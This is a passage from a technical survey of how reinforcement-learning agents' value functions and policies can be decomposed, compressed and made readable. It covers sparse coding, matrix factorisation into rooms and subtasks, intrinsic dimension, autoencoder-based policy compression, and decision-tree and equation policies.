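Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s, and G(s) is the return it collects from s onwards. The last two terms limit the size of the dictionary and the weights.

A Bellman error can replace the error in the return, but the projected Bellman error, which many algorithms minimise, is unsuitable. It counts only the part of the error that the code can express, and for any code, some choice of w brings it to zero. The value term would therefore have no effect on the parts that sparse coding finds.

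The objective is not convex, so adjusting φ, B and w in turn could get stuck in a poor local minimum. Le and colleagues square the absolute-value penalty and assume a dictionary large enough to satisfy a technical convexity condition. They prove that every full-rank local minimum (roughly, one without redundant parts) is then a global minimum. The unsquared penalty worked equally well in practice.

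The theorem guarantees that all such minima reach the same objective value, which is useful for anyone who wants accurate values. It is less useful for interpretation because the minima may still contain different parts. Two successful runs could therefore give a reader different explanations of the same value function.

Le and colleagues ran experiments on three standard control tasks: Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley; Puddle World, where the agent crosses a square with puddles; and Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link pendulum upwards. For each task they learned codes of 100 numbers from 5,000 samples and compared them with six versions of tile coding, a hand-made sparse code that lays several grids over the state space and marks which tile of each grid the agent is in. The learned codes had the lowest final error in Mountain Car and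 Acrobot, although most of the tile codings were several times larger. Two of the tile codings did better in Puddle World, probably because training minimised squared errors while the test measured percentage errors. The learned codes had the lowest squared error in that task too.

Removing the value term made the error about ten times larger. Requiring non-negative codes made the unsupervised version look more reasonable without improving its predictions much.

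The failure of the unsupervised version matters for the analogy with vision, because Olshausen and Field's algorithm was also unsupervised but still found oriented edges. It could find them because edges recurred across its image patches and made the pixels in each patch depend on one another. In Mountain Car, an observation is only a position and a velocity. Any two parts that don't point in the same direction can rebuild every such pair exactly, and nothing in the pairs shows where the hill is. Le and colleagues also conclude that the observations in these tasks have too little structure for reconstruction to find anything useful. Their result may not apply to agents that see a screen, where the observations have plenty of structure, though much of it is unrelated to reward.

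Fitting the values alone was not enough either. When Le and colleagues kept the value term and dropped the reconstruction term, the codes looked much like the unsupervised ones. A single code entry proportional to the return would fit the values perfectly, so the value term alone leaves the other entries unconstrained. With both terms, the codes were about as sparse in each state, but they spread their activity over more parts and changed more smoothly. Le and colleagues describe this pattern of zeros but do not try to name individual parts.

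### Why sparse codes helped agents learn

The values above belonged to fixed policies. An agent that is still improving its policy faces another difficulty, because it updates each estimate using its own estimates for later states. Suppose it computes Q as φ(s, a)·w and adjusts w in proportion to an error δ after taking action a in state s. With step size α, the estimate for any other state and action changes by

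α δ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′)

If the activations are never negative, this product is zero when the two codes share no active units, and it grows as they share more. So when an agent with dense codes steps into a puddle, it also lowers its value estimates for dry places, and then learns from those wrong estimates.

Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2019), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether sparse codes prevent this. They used the same three tasks and a fourth, Catcher. In each they trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 256 units on recorded play, froze it, and let an agent learn only the final weights while it acted. One version of the network had an added penalty on the average activation b of each unit in the last hidden layer:

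log(b/β) + β/b − 1 if b is above a target β, and 0 otherwise

The penalty thus sets no lower limit on a unit's activity. An earlier form also penalized units for activating too little, and in several tasks it made the network denser than having no penalty.

The agents with sparse networks did about as well as agents with tile coding in all four tasks. Those with ordinary networks did poorly in every task and learned nothing in Catcher, even though Liu and colleagues had chosen the settings to make them perform as well as possible. Penalising the size of the weights, or dropping units at random during training, did not help consistently, so the sparsity penalty probably did not work merely by preventing overfitting.

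For Puddle World, they also took five states spread across the square and averaged the number of active units each pair had in common.

| Network | Shared active units, out of 256 | Learned good control in Puddle World |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 8.8 | Yes |
| Random dropping of units | 31.2 | Yes |
| No penalty | 54.0 | No |
| Squared penalty on weights | 111.5 | No |
| Absolute-value penalty on weights | 142.5 | No |

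Only the two networks with the least overlap worked, and their value estimates settled near the true values. In the other three, the estimates for distant states tended to fall together, as one would expect from interference.

Performance does not depend on sparsity alone. In Catcher, two networks with only 2–3% of their units active did badly, perhaps because they were too sparse. The penalty that made networks denser still allowed some learning in all four tasks. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only the k strongest units and setting the rest to zero, but found this ineffective because it left some units permanently inactive and often cut off activity that mattered.

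Rafati and Noelle (2019), in *Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning*, had more success with a similar idea. Their model imitates inhibition between neighbouring neurons in the cortex by subtracting the same amount from every hidden unit's input, chosen so that about 10% of the units stay strongly active. They report benefits in Puddle World, Mountain Car and Acrobot, where ordinary networks had failed. They limit activity from the first step of learning, whereas Liu and colleagues trained their codes in advance, so how a network becomes sparse may matter as much as how sparse it is. Both groups used small classic problems, so their results don't settle whether sparse codes help a large agent.

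The sparse units of Liu and colleagues are easy to interpret because each responds in one small region of Puddle World (for example, "the agent is near the lower left corner"). But a value function described with these units is close to a list of values by region. Laplacian eigenfunctions have the opposite problem, since they are few but spread over the whole environment. Neither description contains a part such as "this room" that would apply to many goals, and finding such a part requires more than one value function.

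### One table, three sets of parts

A small example shows what we can and cannot learn from several value functions. Two rooms, A and B, have two states each, and any of the four states can be the goal. The value is 1 at the goal, 0.8 in the other state of the same room, and 0.2 in both states of the other room. Each column below is the value function for one goal.

| | Goal A1 | Goal A2 | Goal B1 | Goal B2 |
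|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State A2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State B1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| State B2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The best two-part approximation replaces every value within a room with 0.9 and leaves 0.2 everywhere else. It is off by 0.1 in eight entries but still captures 98.8% of the sum of squares. An agent can use it to choose which room to go to, but not which state to choose within that room.

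A singular value decomposition finds this approximation and expresses it using two parts: "everywhere", which is 1 in all four states, and "A minus B", which is 1 in room A and −1 in room B. For a goal in A, the values are 0.55 times "everywhere" plus 0.35 times "A minus B", which gives 0.9 in room A and 0.2 in room B. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the parts or the coefficients. It can express the same table using the parts "room A" and "room B", with coefficients 0.9 and 0.2 for a goal in A.

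NMF doesn't have to return the two rooms as its parts, though most people would find them easier to understand. If one part is 1 in room A and t in room B, and the other is t in room A and 1 in room B, the parts give the same approximation with non-negative coefficients for every t between 0 and 2/9. At t = 0 the parts are the two rooms. At t = 2/9, a goal in room A needs only one part, with coefficient 0.9, because that part has the same shape as the value function for such a goal.

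We can use the sparse coding penalty to choose between these solutions. If every part has length 1, the absolute values of the coefficients for one goal add up as follows.

| Parts | Parts used for a goal in A | Sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere; A minus B | Both | 1.80 |
| Room A; room B | Both | 1.56 |
| Values for a goal in A; values for a goal in B | One | 1.30 |

Sparse coding would therefore select the last pair, and no pair can have a lower sum, because the sum can't be less than the length of the value function. The parts in this pair are typical value functions, one per room, and each extends over all four states. The rooms are sparse in a different sense, since each part is zero in half of the states but every goal uses both parts. All three pairs have exactly the same error, so any preference among them comes from the constraint or penalty that the researcher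 added. Researchers who present readable parts should state which one they used.

### Fragments that follow the walls

Foster and Dayan (2002), in *Structure in the Space of Value Functions*, applied this idea to mazes with 96, 98 and 256 states. Any state could be the goal, each move cost 1, and a move succeeded 80% of the time. The value of a state was the expected cost of reaching the goal, so lower was better. They modelled the value function for goal g as a set of fragments:

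V_g(s) ≈ Σᵢ πᵢ(s) eᵢ(g)

πᵢ(s) is the degree to which state s belongs to fragment i. For each state, these degrees lie between 0 and 1, sum to 1 over the fragments, and are the same for every goal. eᵢ(g) is the typical value in fragment i when the goal is g. In the two-room example, the fragments could be the rooms, with typical values of 0.9 and 0.2.

The algorithm picks a goal at random and finds the typical values that best fit that goal's value function. It then finds which fragment best accounts for each state's value and shifts the state's memberships slightly towards that fragment. After many goals, the memberships reflect which states tend to have similar values wherever the goal is.

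Almost every state belonged to a single fragment, although the model did not explicitly require this. This is probably because the model treats each value as a draw from one fragment rather than a blend of several, which favours clear boundaries. The fragments did not cross the barriers between cells. The algorithm had no coordinates or map, so it can only have inferred the barriers from jumps in the values.

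Four fragments divided the two-room maze sensibly after training on only two goals, but the division was worse when the two goals were close together. The fragments were essentially the same in a maze with the same layout but 392 states instead of 98, which suggests that the number of fragments needed depends on the layout rather than the number of states.

For the largest maze, which had four rooms, Foster and Dayan first fitted four fragments, which matched the rooms, and then divided what was left over into eight smaller fragments. Training on four well-spread goals gave nearly the same result as training on all 256.

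They also tested whether the fragments helped agents learn the way to new goals. Each agent kept an ordinary table with an entry for every state and added a learned value for each fragment. In the two-room maze, these agents learned faster than agents with the table alone and faster than agents with randomly drawn fragments. The comparison with random fragments rules out the possibility that any extra inputs would have helped as much. In the four-room maze, fragments learned from more goals gave a larger benefit.

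Since the agents kept their tables, this is evidence only that the fragments speed up learning. Four numbers couldn't replace the value function because, as in the two-room example, an agent inside a room can't use a constant value to choose a direction. Foster and Dayan also tried fragments in which the value could slope, but the boundaries barely changed and the agents learned no faster.

### Signed parts and whole rooms

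Adding value functions does not normally solve a new task. If one goal lies to the left and another to the right, the average of their value functions may be flat between them, while the best policy goes to the nearer one. Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) describes a class of problems where addition works.

Suppose the state would move from x to x′ with probability p(x′|x) if the agent did nothing. The agent can choose other probabilities u, but pays for the change an amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of u from p, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. Being in state x also costs q(x). The lowest expected total cost from x then satisfies

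v(x) = q(x) + min over u of [ KL(u‖p) + Σ u(x′) v(x′) ]

The minimum in this expression equals −log Σ p(x′|x) e^(−v(x′)). Writing z(x) = e^(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of x, turns the equation into

z(x) = e^(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

This equation is linear in z, so a weighted sum of solutions is another solution. If several tasks differ only in the cost of finishing at each exit, the agent can solve a new task by adding their desirabilities with suitable weights wₖ. The best policy for the new task mixes the policies for the old tasks. In state x, the share of policy k is proportional to wₖzₖ(x).

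Todorov then looked for the smallest set of parts that would cover a family of tasks. In his example, the agent moved within a disk that had an L-shaped obstacle and 24,520 interior states, and each of the 200 tasks had a different exit on the rim. He applied a singular value decomposition to the desirabilities and found that either 70 or 40 parts approximated them well. The ten most important parts resembled harmonic functions, which are smooth waves with positive and negative regions, much like Laplacian eigenfunctions.

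A desirability z is an exponential and must be positive, but sums of signed waves sometimes fell below zero near the rim, leaving the cost −log z undefined there. Parts of the rim away from the target have a cost of nearly 13, and therefore a desirability of about 0.000002, so a tiny error can make the sum negative. Positive errors can matter too. Adding 0.001 to z changes a cost of 2 by less than 0.01, but it lowers a cost of 10 to 6.9. The squared error barely reflects such errors, because it depends almost entirely on the states where z is large. Todorov mentions that a decomposition restricted to positive numbers gave more localised parts in preliminary work.

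Earle, Saxe and Rosman (2017) took this approach in *Hierarchical Subtask Discovery With Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*. They put the desirabilities for many tasks side by side in a table Z and approximated it by DW, where D holds k non-negative parts and W holds the non-negative amount of each part in each task. They minimised a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the squared error.

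In a maze of nested rooms, a decomposition into 16 parts produced one part for each of the 16 rooms. Many earlier methods for dividing up such mazes found doorways because they looked for single states that many paths go through, whereas a part in D can cover a whole region. Earle and colleagues then treated the 16 parts as the states of a smaller problem and decomposed its solutions into four parts, which were the quadrants of the maze. An agent could therefore plan which quadrant to reach, then which room, then which cell.

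Their taxi example is more informative because its parts represent the passenger's status rather than places. A taxi moves in a five-by-five grid, and a passenger waits at one of four locations or sits in the taxi, which gives 125 states. With five parts, four stood for "the passenger is at this location", wherever the taxi was, and the fifth for "the passenger is in the taxi". To take a passenger from one location to another, an agent would first give weight to the part for being in the taxi and then to the part for the destination, which is a description of the task that a person could have written.

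The researcher still has to choose k. Earle and colleagues suggest the smallest k at which adding another part reduces the error by less than the previous addition did. In the taxi domain, the error curve bends at k = 5. On a curve that flattens steadily, however, this rule would select the smallest k it could test, so it needs a curve with a clear bend. The choice of k also affects every part, because NMF recomputes the whole set when k changes. A part found at k = 9 may therefore have no counterpart at k = 16, whereas a singular value decomposition keeps its existing parts when another is added.

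They also note that the factorisation is not unique when every entry of Z is positive, as in the two-room table, so the rooms in their pictures are one solution among several with about the same error. It is encouraging that Foster and Dayan also found rooms using a different method, but both groups worked with environments built out of rooms. Like the tests Olshausen and Field ran on artificial images composed from known parts, these experiments show that a method can recover structure that is present, but not how much of it exists in the tasks of larger agents.

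### Dividing policies instead of values

Foster and Dayan considered decomposing policies, which determine what an agent does, but chose value functions for two practical reasons. Values are real numbers, so they carry more information than a choice among four moves. Also, several moves are equally good in many states, so two optimal policies can differ arbitrarily. Foster and Dayan admit that their model weights all squared errors in value equally, even though the exact values don't matter as long as the resulting policy is right. They suggest measuring the loss of reward instead.

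A 1995 method by Thrun and Schwartz came close to this. It looked for skills, which are sets of actions that cover whole regions and can be reused across many tasks, and weighed the value lost by using them against the length of the resulting description. In Foster and Dayan's view, little in the method favored finding the natural divisions of an environment, because the description length did not count specifying which skill to use in each state.

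Another option is to decompose the parameters of policies. Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues (2014), in *Online Multi-Task Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, developed a method for an agent that meets its tasks one after another. It writes the parameters of the policy for task t as

θₜ = L sₜ

L is a dictionary that all tasks share, and sₜ is a sparse list of coefficients for task t. With each new task, the agent can use what it learned from earlier ones and improve the dictionary. Bou Ammar and colleagues report that this greatly sped up learning on several dynamical systems, including a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Sreenivasan, Bou Ammar and Eaton (2014), in *Online Multi-Task Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning*, let an agent share knowledge between tasks while learning values, and had good preliminary results on a set of Mountain Car tasks.

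Faster learning shows that the tasks have something in common, but whether a person can interpret the columns of L depends on the kind of policy. If the action is a weighted sum of measured quantities, each column is a small controller, and the complete policy adds up their actions in proportion to the task's coefficients. For a cart on a track, one column might push the cart back towards the centre and another might slow it down, and the coefficients would set the strength of each for a particular cart.

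This does not work for neural networks, because adding the parameters of two networks does not add their behaviours. Reordering a network's hidden units also changes its list of parameters without changing its actions, so two networks with identical policies may have parameters that look unrelated. A dictionary of network parameters makes sense mainly for networks that started from the same parameter values and stayed close to them.

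Sparse coding can also be applied to recorded behaviour instead of parameters. *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (2024) uses a version of NMF for sequences. Each column of its data table holds the state and action at one time step. The method looks for J patterns, each up to L steps long, and a table of zeros and ones that marks when each pattern occurs, so that together they reconstruct the recording. Each pattern is a stretch of behaviour that a person can watch, such as "walk to the door and open it". However, the patterns describe only what the agent did in the recorded situations.

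### Which tasks belong in the collection?

All of these parts depend on the tasks in the table, and Earle and colleagues stress that their method does not simply factorise the environment. If the goal in the two-room example is always in room A, two parts reproduce the two remaining value functions exactly. A singular value decomposition gives one part that is high in room A and low in room B, and another that is 1 in A1, −1 in A2 and 0 in room B. The second part captures the distinction between the two states of room A, which was missing before, and neither part is specific to room B.

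Only an extreme imbalance produces this change. If goals occur in both rooms but more often in A, the best two-part approximation under squared error stays the same, with 0.9 within rooms and 0.2 across, until goals in A are about 70 times as common as goals in B. The threshold is so high because values differ much more between the rooms than within them. For parts of this kind, including some goal in every region seems to matter more than getting the goal frequencies right. Consistent with this, four well-spread goals in Foster and Dayan's mazes were nearly as good as 256, while two neighbouring goals gave a poor division.

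Bellemare and colleagues define their ideal representation using the value functions of all policies in an environment, which avoids choosing which ones to include. But a trained agent follows only one or a few of those policies, so parts that suit the whole set may not suit the agent.

To explain a particular agent, the most defensible collection is probably the tasks it trained on, in the same proportions, with a check that the same parts appear when some of the tasks are left out. This works for an agent that learned to reach many goals. Foster and Dayan suggest it could also work for a system of elevators, whose value function changes between the morning and evening rush while each car's capacity stays the same. An agent that has only learned to win at chess has a single value function, so a researcher who wants a collection must either invent variants of the game or look inside the network.

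## How small can a policy be, and can people read it?

Two networks with the same policy can have very different parameters. This redundancy makes it hard to build a dictionary of parameters, but it also suggests that a policy needs far fewer numbers than its network contains. Researchers have compressed some policies to a handful of numbers, and in one case to a single number. People usually can't interpret those numbers, and the methods that do produce readable policies work quite differently.

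### Why there are fewer behaviours than parameters

A network with a single neuron already shows the redundancy. Suppose a cart is at position x on a track and the network applies the push

u = b tanh(ax)

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and b = −1, the network always pushes the cart towards the centre. With a = −1 and b = 1 it applies exactly the same pushes, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A layer of 32 such neurons allows 2³² combinations of sign flips and 32! orderings, so about 10⁴⁵ parameter settings give the same policy.

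These settings are separate points, so they don't lower the dimension of the space of behaviours. The dimension is lower only if the parameters can change continuously in some directions without affecting behaviour. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, give an example with 1,000 parameters in ten blocks of 100. The parameters in the first block must sum to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on. From any solution, one can move in 990 perpendicular directions and still have a solution, so only the other ten directions matter. Li and colleagues call this number, ten, the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

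The environment can also make policies that choose different actions produce the same behaviour. If a robot's arm already rests against its stop, for example, pushing harder doesn't move it. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, propose that the set of possible behaviours is low-dimensional and that its dimension depends largely on the environment, not on the size of the network.

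### How many numbers a task needs

To estimate the intrinsic dimension of real tasks, Li and colleagues trained networks inside random slices of parameter space. They wrote the D parameters of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is a random starting point and P is a random table with D rows and d columns. Both stay fixed, and training changes only the d numbers in z. In the example with ten blocks, a random slice with ten dimensions almost surely meets the set of solutions, while one with nine almost surely misses it. For real tasks, Li and colleagues raised d until the network performed 90% as well as the best normally trained network.

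| Task | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing Atari Pong from the screen | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Classifying handwritten digits | 199,210 | 750 |

Across digit classifiers whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension changed by a factor of only 1.33. This fits the idea that the task determines the intrinsic dimension, although the evidence comes from classifiers, not policies.

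The pendulum shows that a policy can be described by a few numbers without being readable. The state of a pole on a cart consists of two positions and two velocities, so a controller with one weight for each would also have four numbers, and an engineer could explain all of them. Each of the four numbers in z instead sets how much of one random mixture of all 562 parameters is added to a random network.

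The estimates also depend on how one measures them. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that they vary with the tolerated loss and the optimiser. In its experiments, networks cut down to their largest parameters and then retrained often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than random slices needed.

Training can adjust far fewer parameters when it starts from a capable network. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers that shift its weights along fixed directions. They report that its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on example solutions reached only 83%.

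The gain may be smaller than it looks, because a table in the same paper lists the model's score on these problems before this training as 88.2%, a figure taken from another group. Training the 13 numbers raised the average score on six benchmarks by 9.8 points, compared with 14.9 for training every parameter. The 13 numbers describe a change to the policy, and the model's ability to do arithmetic is still in the billions of frozen parameters.

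### The directions in which training moves

Normal training might also stay within a few directions without being restricted to them. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found signs of this in classifiers in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. The gradient, the direction in which the error changes fastest, soon lay mostly in the few directions where the error curved most sharply, about one for each class.

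Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces*, looked for the same pattern in 12 simulated control tasks. They used two common algorithms: PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, and SAC, which also reuses older experience. Both train an actor, which is the policy network, and a critic, which estimates values. For each network the researchers found the 100 directions of sharpest curvature and computed the share of the gradient g that lies within them:

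‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖²

where the rows of P are the 100 directions. Random directions would capture about 2% for the PPO networks, which have around 5,000 parameters, and 0.14% for the SAC actor, which has around 70,000. The sharp directions captured far more than that, and more for critics than for actors. They also changed slowly. The set found after 100,000 steps of training still overlapped considerably with the set 400,000 steps later.

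A gradient can lie mostly in directions where training makes no lasting progress, so finding most of it in a few directions doesn't show that a policy needs only about 100 numbers. For example, the error 50x² + ½y² has gradient (10, 1) at x = 0.1 and y = 1, so 99% of the gradient's squared length lies along x. With a step size of 0.02, every update turns x into −x, and the error due to x never falls. All the progress comes from y, which shrinks by 2% per step but accounts for only 1% of the gradient's squared length.

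Something similar seems to happen in supervised networks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training stopped improving when updates used only the sharp directions, and continued normally when they used only the others. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same for networks trained in parallel on several machines. Schneider and colleagues suggest training policies within the sharp directions but leave this to future work. Their result therefore describes the shape of the training objective better than the size of a policy.

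Some methods search for policies in a few directions at a time. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Guide Exploration in Robot Policy Learning?* (2026) applies a singular value decomposition to recent updates of a robot policy and searches along the resulting directions. It recomputes these directions throughout training because the objective keeps changing. A search that passes through many small subspaces can end far outside the first one, so it may still take many numbers to describe the finished policy.

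Combining parameters looks more promising in very wide networks. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) compares normal policy networks with linearised ones, in which the effects of parameter changes add up. The difference in return shrank towards zero as the networks got wider, and above roughly 33,000 neurons the returns matched throughout training. A shared dictionary of parameter changes could make sense for such networks. However, only the first layer was trained in this comparison, and most policy networks are much narrower.

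### Compressing policies by their actions

A random slice contains a solution to one task. Tenedini and colleagues wanted a small space that contains many behaviours, so that an agent could search it for whatever task came next. Their method, action-based policy compression, has four steps:

1. Generate between 10,000 and 100,000 policy networks with random parameters. These networks have no training, and no reward is involved.
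2. Record the action that each network chooses in about 3,000 states. Score each network by its average distance from the 15 networks most similar to it, and keep only those with the highest scores.
3. Train an autoencoder on the parameters of the remaining networks. The encoder reduces each parameter list to k numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into a full list of parameters.
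4. Freeze the decoder. To learn a task, search over the k numbers instead of the parameters.

The loss in step 3 is the average over policies and sampled states of

‖π_θ(s) − π_θ̂(s)‖²

where θ is the original parameter list, θ̂ is the rebuilt one, and π_θ(s) is the action that θ gives in state s. The decoder can therefore return any parameters that produce the right actions, and sign flips and reordered neurons cost nothing. Tenedini and colleagues say that earlier methods, which tried to rebuild the parameters themselves, compressed policies by a factor of at most 19.

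Their main tests used Mountain Car with several rewards. They decoded a grid of latent codes and compared the best policy they found with the best in the training collection. On their scale, 0 is the worst performance in the collection and 1 is the best. The table gives averages over three runs, each starting from 50,000 random policies.

| Task | Policy parameters | One number | Two numbers | Three numbers |
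|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand hilltop | 17 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| | 1,185 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| | 121,801 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Drive fast | 17 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| | 1,185 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| | 121,801 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Stay high up | 17 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| | 1,185 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| | 121,801 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

A single number was enough to select a policy with 121,801 parameters that reached the hilltop. But the compression ratio of 121,801 to 1 doesn't count the decoder, which holds the information needed to turn that number into a policy. The decoder's last layer alone has more than three million parameters, because it turns 25 values into 121,801.

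Part of the improvement with more dimensions may come from trying more codes. Tenedini and colleagues tried 100 codes in one dimension, 2,500 in two and 4,913 in three, and the best of 4,913 policies will tend to beat the best of 100 even if the one- and three-dimensional spaces are equally good.

Results for staying high up in Mountain Car were poor in every row of the table. The episode ends when the car reaches the right-hand hilltop, so the car has to stay high without getting there, and random networks rarely do this. The autoencoder was therefore trained on few examples of the behaviour, and little or none of the latent space represented it. Tenedini and colleagues then searched the latent space for good policies on eight tasks, four in Mountain Car and four with a simulated two-joint arm. Their search learned faster than standard algorithms on seven of the tasks but failed to learn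 to stay high up.

### Compressing policies by the states they visit

Matching a policy's actions is a poor way to match its behaviour when small errors add up. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a slightly weaker push at the wrong moment can make the robot fall, which ends the episode. A policy can therefore choose nearly the same actions as the policy it imitates in nearly every state, but fall after fifty steps when the original hops for a thousand.

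Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, therefore compare the states that policies visit. Their method, occupancy-based policy compression, also starts from random networks, 50,000 of them, but lets each one act in the environment. Write dᵢ for the distribution of states that policy i visits and d for the pooled distribution of all the policies. The score of policy i is

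H(dᵢ) + KL(dᵢ‖d)

The entropy H is high if the policy visits a wide range of states, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is high if it visits states that the other policies don't. The average score over all policies equals the entropy of d, so the policies with high scores contribute most to the variety of the collection. Fraschini and colleagues keep the top 5%. In their comparisons, selecting policies by their actions often discarded the rare ones that did well at some task, while selecting by the new score kept more of them.

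They also changed the loss so that the autoencoder minimises the divergence between the pooled states of the original policies and those of the rebuilt ones. To estimate this divergence without running the rebuilt policies, it reweights each recorded run by how much more or less probable the run's actions are under the rebuilt policies. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both sets of policies, so they cancel in the weights.

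In Hopper, Fraschini and colleagues tried every combination of old and new selection with old and new loss, using codes of two numbers. With the old selection, the space held few good policies whichever loss they used. With the new selection, it held good policies, but these were scattered under the old loss and formed connected regions only under the new one. Searching the action-based space failed, but searching larger versions of the space built with the new selection and loss gave returns comparable to those of standard algorithms. For hopping backwards, this search found policies better than any in the collection.

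This failure seems to contradict Tenedini and colleagues, who also tested Hopper and found policies at least as good, on average, as the best in their collection. The results probably differ because they drew 10,000 codes at random and reported the best. That method would find good policies even if only a few were scattered through the space, but a search that moves in small steps would struggle to reach them.

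A disadvantage of the new loss is that a trained agent's code may not represent what that agent does. If the autoencoder rebuilds policy A as policy B and policy B as policy A, the pooled states are the same as before, so the loss is zero even though neither code decodes to its own policy. Fraschini and colleagues relaxed the matching deliberately because they wanted a smooth space to search.

### Do the latent axes mean anything?

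Neither group names the axes of its latent space. Both publish maps of the space coloured by return, which show where the good policies for each task are. A reader can see that policies for driving fast and for reaching the hilltop lie in different regions, but not how a policy changes as the first coordinate increases.

The axes also need not be readable, because neither loss depends on them. If the encoder rotates the codes and the decoder first rotates them back, every rebuilt policy stays the same. The learned Laplacian eigenfunctions had the same problem until researchers changed the objective to single out one solution. Latent spaces are even less constrained, since the encoder could also bend or stretch the codes. The first number of a code could therefore mean quite different things after two successful training runs.

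One could still look for meaning in an axis afterwards by moving along it in small steps and recording the speed, direction and posture of each decoded policy. If changing one coordinate changed only the speed, a person could learn to use it. The published maps show only return, which is not enough to tell whether any coordinate has such an effect.

### Six neurons and a dictionary of images

Simplifying a policy's input can also make the controller smaller. In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu and colleagues (2018) split their agent into a compressor, which turns each screen into a short code, and a controller, which uses the code to choose an action. A screen has more than 100,000 numbers, so a controller that received it directly would need at least that many weights for each neuron. With short codes, a few neurons are enough, and the researchers could train them by evolution, trying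 random variations and favouring those that score well.

The six neurons are only part of the policy, because the compressor keeps learning its dictionary of image parts while the agent plays. Suppose one neuron has a large positive weight on entry 41. To explain the resulting action, a person must know what entry 41 looks like, when it is active, and whether it shows the ball or only some background that happens to appear with the ball. Moving complexity from the controller to the dictionary could be progress, since people can inspect pictures more easily than weights, but the neuron count doesn't measure that progress.

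### Policies as decision trees

Readable policies usually start from inputs that already have names. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", and the answers lead to an action. In the five-by-five grid, with the goal in the top right corner, this tree needs a single question:

*If there is a cell to the right, go right. Otherwise, go up.*

The policy takes a shortest path from every cell. Its average return over the 24 starting cells is 0.66, the same as for a network with an optimal policy.

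Training a good tree directly by reinforcement learning is difficult, because a tree changes in jumps and gradients can't adjust its questions smoothly. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, instead trains a network first and then has a tree imitate it:

1. The network plays, and the method records the states and the network's actions.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these examples.
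3. The tree plays. It makes mistakes and reaches states that the network would have avoided, so the method asks the network what it would do there and adds the answers to the examples.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the method keeps the tree with the best return.

Without step 3, the tree would learn only from the network's own games and would have no examples of how to recover from an error.

VIPER also weights the examples by how much the choice of action matters. Choosing action a in state s lowers the expected return by V(s) − Q(s, a), where V and Q belong to the network's policy. In the grid cell on the edge two steps from the goal, bumping into the wall lowers it by 0.08 and stepping away from the goal lowers it by 0.15. A standard tree algorithm accepts one weight per example, not one per action, so VIPER uses the reduction for the worst action, V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

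The weights can completely change the result when the tree has to be small. For example, a wrong action might reduce the reward by 0.01 in 90 of 100 recorded states, and by 1 in the other ten, which are at the edge of a cliff. If the tree is too small to get both groups right, unweighted imitation fits the 90 states and loses a total reward of 10, while weighted imitation fits the ten cliff states and loses only 0.9. The weighted tree performs much better, even though it agrees with the network far less often.

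Bastani and colleagues report trees that perform as well as the original networks at balancing a pole on a cart and at playing both a toy version of Pong and Atari Pong. For Atari Pong, the tree received quantities such as the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen image. A tree that tested single pixels would be no more readable than a network, so a person or program has to extract useful quantities from the image first, as with the six neurons.

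### Policies as equations

When actions are continuous, such as a force or a steering angle, an equation is often more natural than a tree. SINDy-RL, which Zolman and colleagues published in 2024, builds on a method for finding the equations of physical systems from data. It can fit equations to the environment's dynamics, to the reward, and to a trained policy. To fit a policy, it records the network's actions in many states, then searches a library of candidate terms, such as x, x² and sin x, for a weighted sum of a few terms that reproduces those actions. A simple way is to fit all the terms by least squares, delete those with small weights, and fit the rest again. Sparse coding has the same aim, but here a person writes the dictionary of terms, so every part is readable from the start.

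The single-neuron policy u = −tanh(x) makes a good test because we know exactly what the network does. Suppose that u is added to the cart's position at each step, the reward is −x², and γ = 0.9. The recorded states are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the library contains 1, x, x² and x³. Least squares gives zero weight to 1 and x², and leaves

u ≈ −0.98x + 0.23x³

If we also delete weights below 0.3 and fit again, only u ≈ −0.84x remains. The table compares the returns.

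| Policy | Return from x = 1 | Return from x = 3 |
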